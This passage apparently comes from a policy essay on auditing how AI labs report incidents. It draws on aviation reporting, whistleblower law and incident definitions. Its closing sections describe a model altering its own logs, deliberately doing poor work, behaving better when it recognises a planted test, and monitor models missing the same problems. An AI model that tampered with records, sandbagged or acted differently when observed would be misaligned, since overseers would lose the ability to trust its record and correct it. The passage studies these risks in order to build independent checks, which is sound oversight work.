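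The cross-check needs repeating more often than the rest of the audit, because a new model may cause kinds of incident that the old monitors miss. A lab could read a new random sample after every major release, and the auditor could state which models and monitoring rules her result covers. Her 15% figure would then apply only until the lab replaced either of them, but a finding that nobody opened 18 alerts would remain valid until the lab fixed the problem.

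### Labs lack aviation's legal protections

AI labs and their staff have no equivalent of the federal rules that protect US pilots' reports. Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary reporting systems would work for AI, because AI companies compete more fiercely over information and have almost no unions to help run a program like ASAP. A confidential reporting system for US railroads, modeled on NASA's aviation system, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies.

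The new state laws don't fill this gap. California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who disclose serious dangers or violations, but only if their job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrow coverage to late amendments. The state's general whistleblower law still applies to everyone else. New York's final law leaves out whistleblower protections, according to MultiState. Whistleblower laws are also designed for people who expose their employer, while an engineer who wants to admit giving an agent the wrong permissions needs something closer to just culture.

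A lab can provide some of that itself by writing down such a policy and having someone outside the reporter's team remove names from reports. A lab also depends less on such promises than an airline does, because full logs show many events whether or not anyone reports them.

The harder problem is the company's own fear of liability. An audit report that estimates 200 missed incidents could be useful to anyone suing the lab. Wei and Heim warn that companies may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect opponents to use those records in court. California and New York exempt incident reports from public records requests, but the exemptions do not mention internal audits. Lawmakers could treat labs that disclose their own violations leniently, as the FAA does with airlines. Until they do, some labs may prefer not to look for missed incidents, whatever they promise their staff.

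### No agreed threshold for an incident

Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. They also describe how companies exploit vague definitions. When US car safety rules were unclear about which defect documents manufacturers had to hand over, some denied the problems were related to safety, and one later recalled vehicles for those same problems. Some state laws exempted thefts of encrypted data from reporting, and companies then failed to report cases where the thieves had also taken the key.

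Like AI labs, airlines don't share a single threshold for what counts as an event, but each can calculate a reporting rate from its own limits. A lab likewise needs a written definition that its reviewers can apply consistently. The auditor can test this by having two people separately judge the same 120 flagged sessions. If one confirms 60 incidents and the other 45, and both counts include the nine in the register, she should give the reporting rate as 15% to 20%.

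A lab could also raise its rate by narrowing the definition of an incident. If a new wording cut the 60 incidents to 36 and kept all nine registered ones, the rate would rise from 15% to 25% without any extra reports. To catch this, the auditor can keep a fixed set of old sessions and have reviewers judge them again whenever the definition changes.

Reporting rates are hard to compare between labs without common definitions. A lab with a 40% reporting rate may be better at reporting than one with 15%, or it may just count fewer events as incidents. Regulators could start by defining narrow events that software can check, such as a model connecting to the internet during a sealed test, and leave the cases that need judgment to each lab.

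### A model may shape its own record

A model writes much of its own transcript, and one with access to the logging system might also change the log. This is the most serious objection, because the cross-check depends on an independent record.

The auditor should therefore look for records that the model cannot edit. Separate software can log each command before it runs. Network equipment records outgoing connections, and the websites or servers that the model contacts keep their own records. If the network records show 1,000 outgoing connections from a set of test machines and the transcripts account for 990, she has ten to investigate. She can also ask an engineer to try to alter an old log using only the model's permissions.

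These checks can show what a model did, but not why. A network record can show that a model sent a file, but not whether it understood that it shouldn't. The record also can't reveal that a model deliberately did poor work, which may involve no forbidden action. Brundage and colleagues include tests for deliberate underperformance at AAL-2 but describe such behavior as difficult to detect. A model might also recognize a planted event and behave better than usual, as a crew might with an observer on board.

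A lab may also use other models to read its transcripts, and those could miss the same problems as the model that produced them or give its explanations too much weight. People should read at least part of the random sample without seeing the automated verdicts. If the only records a lab can produce of an activity are ones its models could alter, the auditor should treat the activity as having no usable log, however many transcripts the lab has saved.
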